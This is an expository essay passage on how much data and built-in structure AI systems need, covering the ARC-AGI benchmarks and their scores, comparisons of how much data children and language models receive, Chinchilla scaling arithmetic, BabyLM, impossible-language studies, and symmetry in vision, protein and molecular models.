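Suppose S is 1,000 bits long and the learner starts with 700 of them, so P is 0.7. Training supplies the 300 bits it lacks and repeats 100 that it failed to absorb the first time, so E is 0.4. If 200 bits are missing from both the initial learner and the simplest program that fits the examples, GD is 0.2 and the efficiency is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. A learner that absorbed everything the first time would reach 0.2. One that started with the whole solution would have a GD of 0 and an efficiency of 0, however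 well it performed.

Generalization difficulty is high when the simplest rule that fits the examples is wrong. In Chollet's example, the point −0.75 on a line is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if above 0", but it fails on −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one labels −0.1 correctly.

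Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, so the formula is mainly a guide to designing tests. It is also incomplete for pretrained models, because if training on a task starts after pretraining, the formula counts the relevant information that pretraining left in the model but not how much data that took. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether it is all there is to intelligence.

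### How a puzzle works

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI-1), originally had 1,000 puzzles, 200 of them secret. Each puzzle has about three pairs of coloured input and output grids, plus one more input grid. The solver must draw the matching output grid and gets credit only if every cell is right.

In one puzzle, the input grids contain a red object and a blue object with a gap between them. In the outputs, the red object is touching the blue one. A solver could proceed like this:

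1. Group neighbouring cells of the same colour into objects.
2. Compare each input with its output, and notice that the red object has kept its shape but moved.
3. Propose a rule, such as "red moves down three cells", and discard it if the distance or direction differs in another pair.
4. Try "red moves towards blue until they touch", which fits every pair.
5. Apply this rule to the new input and draw the result.

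These steps assume that cells form objects, that objects persist and that contact matters. Chollet took such assumptions from a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge. The full list covers objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry, including symmetry and containment. The puzzles avoid words, arrows and anything else people have to learn from their culture. Chollet also recommended hard-coding these principles into general AI systems, taking a side in the dispute over innate structure.

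For each of the original puzzles, at least one of three people with high IQs found the solution. Two people who later tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues report in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Between two and ten untrained members of the public tried each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025, and at least two of them solved it. These results show that people can solve all the puzzles, but not that a typical person would.

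### Scores from 2020 to 2026

Progress was slow at first. The winner of a 2020 contest solved 20% of the private puzzles by searching through programs, and the best score in early 2024 was only about 34%. Meanwhile, developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025).

The top score then jumped to 53% in the 2024 contest, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it. The winning system used *test-time training*, adjusting a pretrained network's weights on each new puzzle's example pairs before answering. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, whose training had included public ARC puzzles, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation.

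ARC-AGI-2 remained difficult for AI systems for less than two years. The table combines results from Chollet and colleagues, Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025), The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The results cover different sets of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little.

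| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model by itself | 4.9% | Not reported |
| November 2025 | NVARC, the contest winner, with test-time training and many synthetic puzzles | 24% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro by itself | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with software from the start-up Poetiq that makes it check and revise its answers | 54% | $31 |
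| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 with Poetiq's software | 75% | Under $8 |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, the contest winner | 91.25% | Not reported |

Four teams passed 85% in the 2026 contest. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a top-ranked system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. The system used an open language model with 176 billion weights, compressed to run on four graphics processors. Several agents separately wrote and tested programs to transform the grids, and a further step inspected and revised their answers. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices rather than to any single component.

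In March 2026, ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can complete all the games, but every leading model scored below 1% at launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that part of the problem was memory. GPT-5.6's score tripled when the software around it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

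By September, GPT-6 Astra was scoring 62.7% in the standard setup, where the whole test cost $26,000. It scored 99.9% for $19,000 in a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, also with its reasoning preserved. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard setup in December with 81.2%.

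### Networks trained only on the puzzles

Most of these systems were pretrained on an enormous amount of text. Several small networks have done surprisingly well on the puzzles without any text training, which makes it easier to tell where their priors came from.

CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, creates a new network of 76,000 random weights for each puzzle and trains it on that puzzle alone. Training minimises the description length of the known grids, with the network and its input as the model. One rule that covers every pair of input and output grids takes fewer bits than describing each pair separately, so the network tends to fill in the missing grid by the same rule. The method uses only gradient descent and doesn't search through programs. Chollet and colleagues report that CompressARC solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, at about 20 minutes each on one consumer graphics card,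 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

CompressARC has no pretraining, but Liao and Gu built priors into its architecture by hand, and these supply some of what other systems learn from data. The architecture is equivariant, so swapping two colours in a puzzle, for example, swaps them in the answer.

Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has seven million weights and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It stores the puzzle, a draft answer and a list of numbers that holds intermediate results. A two-layer network updates the intermediate results several times, then uses them to revise the draft. This process repeats up to 16 times. During training, the loss compares each draft with the correct answer, so the network learns to improve flawed answers.

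TRM reuses the same weights, so it can do many steps of computation with few weights to fit. Jolicoeur-Martineau also trained it on only 1,000 very hard sudokus, and it solved 87.4% of new ones. A larger version, with twice as many layers but half as many updates to the intermediate results, solved 79.5%.

It is less clear that recursion explains the results on ARC. TRM simplified an earlier system, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which had 27 million weights and scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1. An analysis by ARC Prize found that training the earlier system on successive drafts raised its accuracy from 19% to 39%, but that its recursive design added only about three points over an ordinary network. Vakde then nearly matched TRM with a small, fairly standard transformer in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. The transformer trained from scratch for an hour and a half on the public training puzzles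 and the example pairs of the test puzzles, and the entire run cost 67 cents. It also scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), which won an honourable mention in the 2025 contest, gained more from priors about images. Keya Hu and colleagues placed the puzzle grids at varying sizes and positions on a larger canvas, and trained a standard image network to turn one picture into another. This favours rules that still work when an object moves or changes size. They trained the network only on ARC puzzles, with test-time training, and the method reached 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1. By December 2026, a network with 76 million weights trained from scratch had scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, more than the pretrained model that won the previous year's contest.

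These networks show that learning the core knowledge priors does not require text from the whole internet. But most of them learned from puzzles that people had designed to teach those priors. Vakde notes that every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. The designers put their knowledge into the data, much as people do when they write out the intermediate steps of a parity problem.

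In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger tried a system without neural networks. It uses hand-written detectors for core knowledge to guide a search for programs that compress a puzzle's examples. The system solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. These scores support Case and Danger's conclusion that symbolic methods should supplement neural networks, not replace them.

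### Added search or better priors?

The record up to 2025 suggests that deep learning needed something extra. Making language models 10,000 times larger raised scores on ARC-AGI-1 only a little, but scores rose quickly once systems began to adapt to each puzzle. Poetiq's software raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points without changing its weights. However, test-time training, one way of adapting to each puzzle, is still gradient descent on a neural network. It mainly changes when the network learns rather than how, so it is weak evidence that AI needs anything beyond deep learning.

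The results from 2026 give more support to the view that better-trained models supply the priors themselves. Frieder's system did not train any weights on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Its agents tested hypotheses about the rules, recorded the results in files, and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra turned its observations of each game into compact logical rules, written in a shorthand it developed itself. In 2019, Chollet had expected people to write such a language by hand for program synthesis. Memory and the ability to run programs still raised scores considerably, so they supplement deep learning, but the core knowledge came from training.

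"Training" here may mean more than pretraining on text. Developers also use reinforcement learning, and they rarely publish how many similar puzzles their models were trained on. Chollet wanted puzzles that nobody could practise for and that were hard to generate artificially, but by 2025 the contest winner was relying heavily on synthetic ones. Chollet and colleagues warn that leading models may now overfit to this kind of task even though the test puzzles are secret. ARC-AGI-3 is better protected because its games were new in 2026, but a few months is long enough for developers to create similar ones.

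Chollet's position has partly changed. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* still says that scaling has brought no progress in adapting to novelty, and that no leading language model can solve an example puzzle printed in the book. The 2026 scores contradict the first claim. In the January 2026 report, Chollet and colleagues accept that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence, meaning the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They argue that these models can reliably automate tasks if pretraining covers the relevant knowledge and the answers can be checked. But they think the models' reasoning is tied to their knowledge in a way that human reasoning is not, and that separating the two will take new ideas.

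ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against a strict version of this, because its games require little knowledge beyond the core priors and Astra learned them in fewer actions than most people. Chollet and colleagues have a stronger case when they say the remaining gap is in efficiency. ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a model needs once a game begins, but not how much data it needed beforehand. ARC Prize is now developing ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, to test whether systems can invent new ideas and not just apply known ones.

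## How much data a child needs and how much a model needs, from 2019

A leading model has trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime before it is tested on its first ARC-AGI-3 game. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that a child surrounded by talk hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by age 5 and a little over 200 million by age 20. Reading two or three books a week from childhood on can raise the total to about 400 million. Children who hear little speech get roughly a tenth as much, and they still learn to reason about new tasks, such as the rules of a new board game.

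In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel reaches a similar figure with a different calculation. A person who takes in 2,000 words per waking hour has taken in about 210 million words by age 18 (2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18). Patel puts the training data of the newest models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that disputes what such comparisons mean, lists 15 to 40 trillion tokens for recent open models.

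| Learner | Language received |
|---|---|
| Child of 5 | 6 to 60 million words |
| Adult of 20 | 30 to 200 million words, or 400 million with heavy reading |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 500 billion tokens |
| Recent open models | 15 to 40 trillion tokens |
| Leading models in 2026 | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens |

Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times an adult's 200 million words, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times as much. A token is a little shorter than a word, but that hardly matters at this scale.

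Part of the ratio reflects how much more a model learns than a child, including dozens of languages and something about nearly every profession. Frank also warns that researchers give models complex tests and children simple ones with plenty of help. But adults pass most of the tests that models pass, so Frank expects a gap to remain and suggests three explanations: what children inherit through evolution, what they take in through their senses, and how they learn through conversation.

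### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun thinks that counting words misses most of a child's data. In July 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he put all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes and said a four-year-old has taken in about the same amount through vision alone. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, so that works out to about 2 megabytes a second.

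LeCun used to claim that a child receives far more data than a language model. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) gives his earlier calculation, in which two million optic nerve fibres each carry 10 bytes a second, for a total of 20 megabytes a second, or about 10¹⁵ bytes in four years. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), he compared this with 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which gave the child about fifty times as much data as the model. The gap has since closed because the estimate for vision fell tenfold and the estimate for text rose fivefold.

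The lower rate is more plausible. The LessWrong post cites measurements on guinea pig retinas that suggest about 10 *bits* per fibre per second. Allowing for the overlap between what the two eyes see, that comes to 12 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes, a second. At that rate, a child would have received about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by age 12. This is 15 times as much as a text collection of 40 trillion tokens, which contains about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits if each token carries four bits. But the child's total doesn't allow for repetition, and a child looks at the same rooms and faces for years.

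Patel and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who replied to the LessWrong post, both point out that people born blind are not at a severe disadvantage, except in tasks that require sight. They should be if the volume of visual data explained human intelligence. Byrnes adds that the same is true of people who are both deaf and blind. Neither cites a study, but the observation is hard to dispute.

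The strength of this evidence depends on how much data the other senses supply. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that vision supplies over 99% of sensory data. If so, a blind 12-year-old has received about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits, or 15% of the amount in the model's training text. The post guesses instead that the other senses together supply about as much as vision, in which case the blind child has still received much more data than the model. So the evidence counts strongly against vision as the explanation, but less strongly against sensory experience in general. Touching, moving and talking to people may help for reasons that have little to do with the number of bits.

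### What fits in a genome

Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals are born with highly structured brains, built from instructions in the genome, that let them learn quickly. In his view, most animal behaviour does not come from clever learning algorithms.

The genome is too small to list the brain's connections. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, so listing 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four possibilities, so it holds 6 billion bits, about 600,000 times too few. Zador concluded that the genome must contain compact rules for wiring, and suggested that this bottleneck favours wiring that is useful in many situations. A rule such as "connect each cell of this type to its nearest neighbours of that type" could set billions of connections with a few hundred bits, and convolution is the same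 kind of rule.

Patel uses the size of the genome to answer people who compare evolution to pretraining. Leading models take up terabytes, so a genome could not hold the equivalent of their weights. Patel gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, which is four times too high, apparently from counting a whole byte for each base pair. The correct figure slightly strengthens the argument.

But the argument only rules out evolution as a source of finished weights. An inherited bias could still save an enormous amount of data, even if the rule behind it is short. For example, it takes one sentence to state that the order of ten objects doesn't matter, and by Tahmasebi and Jegelka's theorem, building in that rule can help as much as having up to 3.6 million times as many examples. Patel accepts a version of this, suggesting that evolution found good settings for learning and good loss functions,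 while the learning itself happens within a lifetime. Evolution's solution is hard to copy because nobody has worked out what most of these rules are.

### Would a big enough model need as little data as a person?

Larger models generally need less data to reach a given loss, and the brain is very large. The LessWrong post estimates that it has 150 trillion synapses, about 15 times the rumoured 10 trillion weights of Claude Mythos, one of the largest models. If a synapse is equivalent to about one weight, size may explain much of the gap in data needs between children and models.

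Patel's reply uses a formula from DeepMind's 2022 paper on a model called Chinchilla. It predicts the loss L of a language model with N weights, trained on D tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The second term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs.

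Training takes computation roughly in proportion to N × D. When a developer has divided a fixed amount of computation between the two in the best way, trading a little of one for the other no longer lowers the loss. Calculus turns this condition into αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the second term is β/α times the third, and together they equal (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now suppose the number of weights becomes infinite. The second term vanishes, and the third can grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss is back where it started. The amount of data can therefore shrink by a factor of

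(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the published exponents, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, this is about 8.5. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that DeepMind's fitting procedure had stopped too early. Its corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, give about 7.1. A later fit in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives about 6. Patel's "~10" therefore slightly overstates the benefit of larger models, but the conclusion holds. With the corrected exponents, a model 15 times larger would need only about a quarter of the data, which hardly affects a gap of 50,000 or more.

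The reduction in data depends heavily on the starting ratio of tokens to weights, though. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, note that developers who want a model that is cheap to run may train it on 2,000 tokens per weight, a hundred times the best ratio for training. Starting from that ratio, the same formula implies that unlimited weights would cut the data needed about 160-fold. This supports the LessWrong post's explanation of self-driving cars, whose networks have to fit on the vehicle. Tesla's current hardware has room for about 32 billion weights at most, several thousand times fewer than the brain has synapses.

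A more basic problem with putting people on this curve is that the formula predicts how well a model guesses the next token. According to the LessWrong post, even the language models of 2022 were better at this than people are. Someone who has heard 200 million words never reaches the loss of a model trained on trillions. The curve can show that larger models won't reach that loss with a person's amount of text, but people's abilities don't depend on reaching it.

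### Spending computation instead of data

The Chinchilla runs mostly used each token once, because text was plentiful and computation was limited. Kim and colleagues studied the opposite case. They limited the training data to 200 million tokens, close to the amount of language a young adult has encountered, and set no limit on computation.

The usual methods soon stopped helping. After too many passes through the data, a model began to memorise it and did worse on new text, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The remedy was to use 30 times the normal strength of *weight decay*, a standard technique that pulls every weight towards zero during training. Loss then fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

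Training several models separately and averaging their predictions worked better still. Three models with 300 million weights each beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues estimate that the best combination of these methods would need 5.17 times less data than the standard recipe. In a separate test on mathematical text, similar methods did better with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with 73 billion.

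Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also trained their models to predict text in which random tokens were missing, which makes it harder to rely on accidental details of a passage. This had about the same effect as training on 1.3 times as much data. They also found that the Chinchilla formula fits badly when data are scarce. Because it adds separate terms for model size and data, it implies that extra data lower the loss by the same amount for models of every size, but larger models gained more in their experiments. Their own formula links model size and data, but it also has a limit that adding more weights cannot overcome.

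These methods are general biases against complicated or fragile solutions, and none involves any knowledge of language or the world. Developers had neglected them because new text was easier to get. Even if the gains of 7.1, 5.17 and 1.3 multiplied, which is optimistic, the combined gain would be less than fiftyfold. That would help a developer who is running out of text a great deal, but models would still need at least a thousand times as much data as people.

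### What players bring to a new game

The LessWrong post attributes much of the remaining gap to unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent more than 15 years learning about objects, motion and other people, while a new network starts with random weights.

Its best evidence is a 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, who removed the cues that players rely on from a simple platform game. They replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, used background textures to hide which surfaces and ladders were usable, made similar things look different, and in one version rotated the game so that gravity pulled sideways. Each change slowed people down. When the researchers hid the main cues about objects together, the time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many resorted to memorising sequences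 of moves. A reinforcement learning agent, tested on a smaller version, was mostly unaffected because it had no prior knowledge about things like ladders to rely on, though it did slow down when similar things looked different.

As with Frostbite, the players' prior knowledge could have been innate or learned, so the result fits Zador's view and LeCun's equally well. But it does mean that how long someone takes to learn a game is a poor measure of the brain's learning algorithm.

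The post's other main explanation is imagined experience. A system that has learned a world model can practise inside it and so learn more from each real event. EfficientZero V2, a descendant of MuZero, learned each of 26 Atari games from about two hours of play and beat the human baseline on 15 of them. DeepMind's DQN had needed hundreds of hours. But on nine games, including Frostbite, no deep learning system in the comparison matched the human baseline. Most of these games require a player to explore or plan for a long time before scoring, and knowing what objects such as ladders and keys are for helps with that.

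Byrnes objects that simulated practice still counts as practice. If a program plays 100 real games of chess and simulates 40 million more, the 40 million are an important part of how it learns. He adds that people can't do the same unnoticed, because someone replaying a memory is not taking in much else. This is a fair objection to treating such programs as models of the brain. But for an engineer with scarce data, the program is still more sample-efficient because it needs fewer real games.

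Byrnes's second objection is harder to answer. If prior experience explains how teenagers learn to drive, a general learning algorithm should be able to learn from 18 years' worth of videos, books and virtual worlds, followed by thirty hours in a car. Byrnes argued that no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person, because companies would already be using one that could. The post's author agreed that a few ideas are missing, but expected them to resemble current methods. They also gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, given about two years of varied driving, could match a human driver.

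Patel makes a related point about language models, which do have enormous prior experience. After pretraining, developers still pay hundreds of experts to produce examples of each new skill, and reinforcement learning may use hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem that a student might do once or twice. According to the post, however, a model can pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in its prompt. GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is stronger evidence of the same ability. Both descriptions are accurate, because current models learn quickly from material in their context but slowly when learning requires changing their weights. People seem to need little data for either immediate or lasting learning.

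### Training on a child's share of words

Since 2023, a yearly contest called BabyLM has tested what models can learn from realistic amounts of language. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two standard tracks allow up to 10 million or 100 million words. Frank's talkative household provides the larger amount in a little over eight years. Models may go through the text ten times, and *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules do not limit computation.

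A common test, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best scores in the contest's new multilingual track on 6 May 2026 were 80.75% for English after about 100 million words, and 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese after 50 million. The paper's own French model scored 85.97% on a similar test, though scores in different languages aren't directly comparable.

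A network can therefore learn most of the grammar in these tests from about as many words as a child hears, without vision, a body or conversation. This is evidence against the strongest claims about how much grammar must be innate. But grammar is only part of what children learn. Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained on human amounts of text produced incoherent continuations at best and could not learn from examples in a prompt, the way a child can learn a new game from examples. Training the leading models on trillions of tokens seems to add mainly knowledge and reasoning.

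The LessWrong post reports that BabyLM contestants who put easier text first saw little improvement. This is some evidence about whether children learn efficiently because adults start with easy material, as people often suggest.

### Languages that no child would learn

Noam Chomsky attributes the speed at which children learn language to a universal grammar, an innate bias that restricts which languages people can learn. In 2023, Chomsky and two co-authors argued that language models lack this bias, since they learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". An impossible language breaks a rule that all human languages seem to follow. For example, its grammar might depend on counting words, whereas real grammars depend on how words group into phrases.

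Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim in 2024 by altering English text in several ways and training a small model, GPT-2, on each version. The model learned ordinary English most efficiently. The linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald took this and similar results as evidence that models share some human biases. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) mentions one candidate, a preference for languages in which words that predict each other are close together.

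Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, reply that some impossible languages were hard for GPT-2 to learn for uninteresting reasons. One shuffled the words of each sentence at random, so there was no order to learn. Another used a different fixed shuffle for each sentence length, so GPT-2 in effect had to learn many languages at once. GPT-2 learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English.

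Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, extended the test to nine languages. In one impossible version, a marker that belonged directly after each verb appeared three words later, so the model had to count. Another version reversed the rest of the sentence after a random point. In most cases, GPT-2 learned the real and impossible versions about equally well, and sometimes did better on the impossible one. Its performance differed more between real languages than between a language and its altered versions.

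Any preference models have for natural languages over altered ones seems to weaken with size. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) trained three families of models on BabyLM text and found that they could learn altered languages as long as the changes preserved meaning, and that larger models were less sensitive to grammatical structure.

On balance, Bowers and Mitchell are right that these models don't have a strict universal grammar, but it is less clear that people have one. Nobody can raise a child on reversed English, so the evidence about people comes largely from brain scans and from which languages exist. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that history and communication needs also shape languages.

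A model can have a useful bias and still eventually learn an impossible language, because enough evidence can override a soft bias, like the penalty on Wilson's polynomial. Learning speed is therefore the informative measure, and the results on it are mixed. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) describes one study in which models reached about the same level on real and altered languages but took longer to learn the altered ones.

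How a model generalises from ambiguous examples is more relevant to the data gap. To turn "the boy who can swim will win" into a question, English speakers move "will", the auxiliary verb of the main clause, and ask "will the boy who can swim win?" A learner that had seen only simpler sentences might instead move the first auxiliary verb and ask "can the boy who swim will win?" *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes early networks that learned a word-order rule like this. In later work, networks trained on the same sentences with a different objective learned the rule based on clauses. Neither the data nor any built-in grammar had changed, so a general training objective can supply some of the bias that Chomsky considers innate.

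Deliberately adding a linguistic bias has so far saved only modest amounts of data, and nobody has yet found a bias that reduces the data needed by a factor of thousands. Hu and colleagues trained a model on formal languages first, and it needed a third fewer tokens. Bowers and Mitchell, who believe that children rely on innate linguistic knowledge, report that another attempt to give a network such knowledge did not make it much more efficient.

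## Built-in structure against scale in vision, proteins and molecules, from 2020

Building convolution or exact symmetries into a network can provably let it learn from far fewer examples. This matters less when examples are plentiful, so since 2020 researchers have been removing built-in structure from networks and adding data or computation instead, to see what is lost.

### Images without convolution

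In 2020, researchers at Google introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into small squares, treats each one as a token and combines them using attention. A convolutional network starts by comparing neighbouring pixels, but a Vision Transformer can link any two squares from the first layer on and has to learn which squares are next to each other.

The Vision Transformer was less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but more accurate than the best of them after pretraining on hundreds of millions of images. This looked like another case of Sutton's bitter lesson, with convolution helping on the smaller dataset but limiting accuracy on the larger ones.

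In 2023, however, researchers at Google DeepMind pretrained convolutional networks on a similarly large dataset, and the networks matched Vision Transformers with about the same amount of computation. So the 2020 result shows that convolution becomes unnecessary with enough data, much as LeCun had claimed in 2018, but not that it starts to hurt performance.

Networks can also learn much of a symmetry that isn't built into them. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measured the equivariance of many vision models, meaning how closely their outputs follow changes to their inputs. An architectural fix designed to improve equivariance helped, but larger datasets, larger models and modern training methods helped much more. The learned symmetry was less reliable on test images than on training images, and least reliable on unfamiliar kinds of image.

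Training on transformed copies can even work better than building the symmetry into the network. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) compared networks designed to be unaffected by left-right flips with ordinary networks trained on flipped copies. The ordinary networks did better with small and medium training sets. If the copies only taught the symmetry, the networks with it built in should have done better, so the copies must also help training in some other way.

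### What AlphaFold dropped

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted these shapes far more accurately than earlier programs. It had two main pieces of geometric structure. The first was a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. The network refined these entries in triangles, using the entries for A and B and for B and C to update the one for A and C, because the distances between three points constrain one another. The second was a final stage that treated each amino acid as a rigid body with a position and an orientation, so that rotating the whole protein would not affect the calculation.

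AlphaFold 3, from 2024, kept the table and the triangles but dropped the built-in handling of rotation. It starts from random atom positions and gradually corrects them, using a network that learned about rotation from rotated copies of the training structures. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) cites it as a prominent case in which researchers found no benefit from equivariance. AlphaFold 3 is not a controlled test, because it also changed many other things, including the range of molecules it covers.

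*SimpleFold* (2025) also removed the table and the triangles, leaving general-purpose transformer blocks. Its largest model, with 3 billion weights, was competitive on standard folding tests, and accuracy improved steadily with model size. But its training data included many structures that earlier folding models had predicted, so it may have learned from them some of the geometry that AlphaFold 2's designers built in.

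### How a correct constraint saves examples

Suppose a molecule's true energy is 3, and a network predicts 2 for the molecule and 5 for its mirror image, which has the same energy. The squared errors are 1 and 4, or 2.5 on average. The average of the two predictions is 3.5, and its squared error is 0.25. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) gives the general rule that, for squared error and similar losses, averaging a network's predictions over all equivalent versions of an input produces an error no larger than the average error of the separate predictions. An equivariant network's predictions for these versions already agree, so it needs fewer examples to reach the same accuracy.

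How long this advantage lasts depends on the scaling law. Suppose a network's error after training on D examples is B/D^0.3, and a constraint makes each example worth ten. The error is then B/(10D)^0.3, which is about half as large at every D. If the errors start at 0.10 without the constraint and 0.05 with it, a thousand times more data cuts them to about 0.013 and 0.006. The constrained network still has about half the error, but the difference has shrunk from 0.05 to less than 0.007, which may be too small to matter.

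A constraint that also raises the exponent, say from 0.3 to 0.4, becomes more valuable with scale. If the constrained network starts with half the error of the unconstrained one, it would have a quarter of the other's error with a thousand times more data. If the constraint is slightly wrong, the unconstrained network eventually overtakes the constrained one. The experiments therefore have to measure the exponents as well as the errors.

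### Two sets of scaling curves

Brehmer's team measured them on a simulation of rigid objects that fall and collide. Rotating the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, rotates the outcome in the same way. The team compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one, using training budgets of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The lowest error for a budget of C operations was about

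1.03/C^0.268 for the ordinary transformer

0.14/C^0.236 for the equivariant transformer

The equivariant network's error was about half as large throughout this range, and the ordinary network would need about 13 times as much computation to match it. The ordinary network's curve is slightly steeper, so the two formulas give equal errors at about 10²⁷ operations, 100 million times the largest budget in the experiment. But the margins of error on the exponents overlap, so the curves may be parallel.

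The practical advantage is smaller than these figures suggest. Two models with the same theoretical number of operations could differ by up to a factor of ten in real training time, partly because the equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently. The equivariant network's lead grew when examples were scarce, but the ordinary network caught up if it trained for thousands of passes on transformed copies of the examples. The ordinary network also had some built-in structure. It treated the parts of a scene as an unordered set, and both networks had to keep each object rigid, which improved the results substantially.

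Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a much larger effect. Their networks learned *interatomic potentials*, which predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. When a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples and estimated how each kind scaled with computation by fitting an exponent.

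| Network | How it handles rotation | Exponent | Extra computation needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | No built-in symmetry | 0.142 | 130-fold |
| EGNN | Built in, using simple vectors | 0.173 | 55-fold |
| GemNet-OC | Built in, using distances and angles | 0.255 | 15-fold |
| eSEN | Built in, using finer descriptions of direction | 0.403 | 6-fold |

On these figures, the curves for the plain network and eSEN meet below 10¹⁵ operations, a trivial amount, and then move steadily apart. Adding five rotated copies of each molecule did not help the plain network catch up. It multiplied the computation by six and left the exponent the same. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude, against the bitter lesson, that designers should not leave a network to discover fundamental symmetries by itself, especially at scale.

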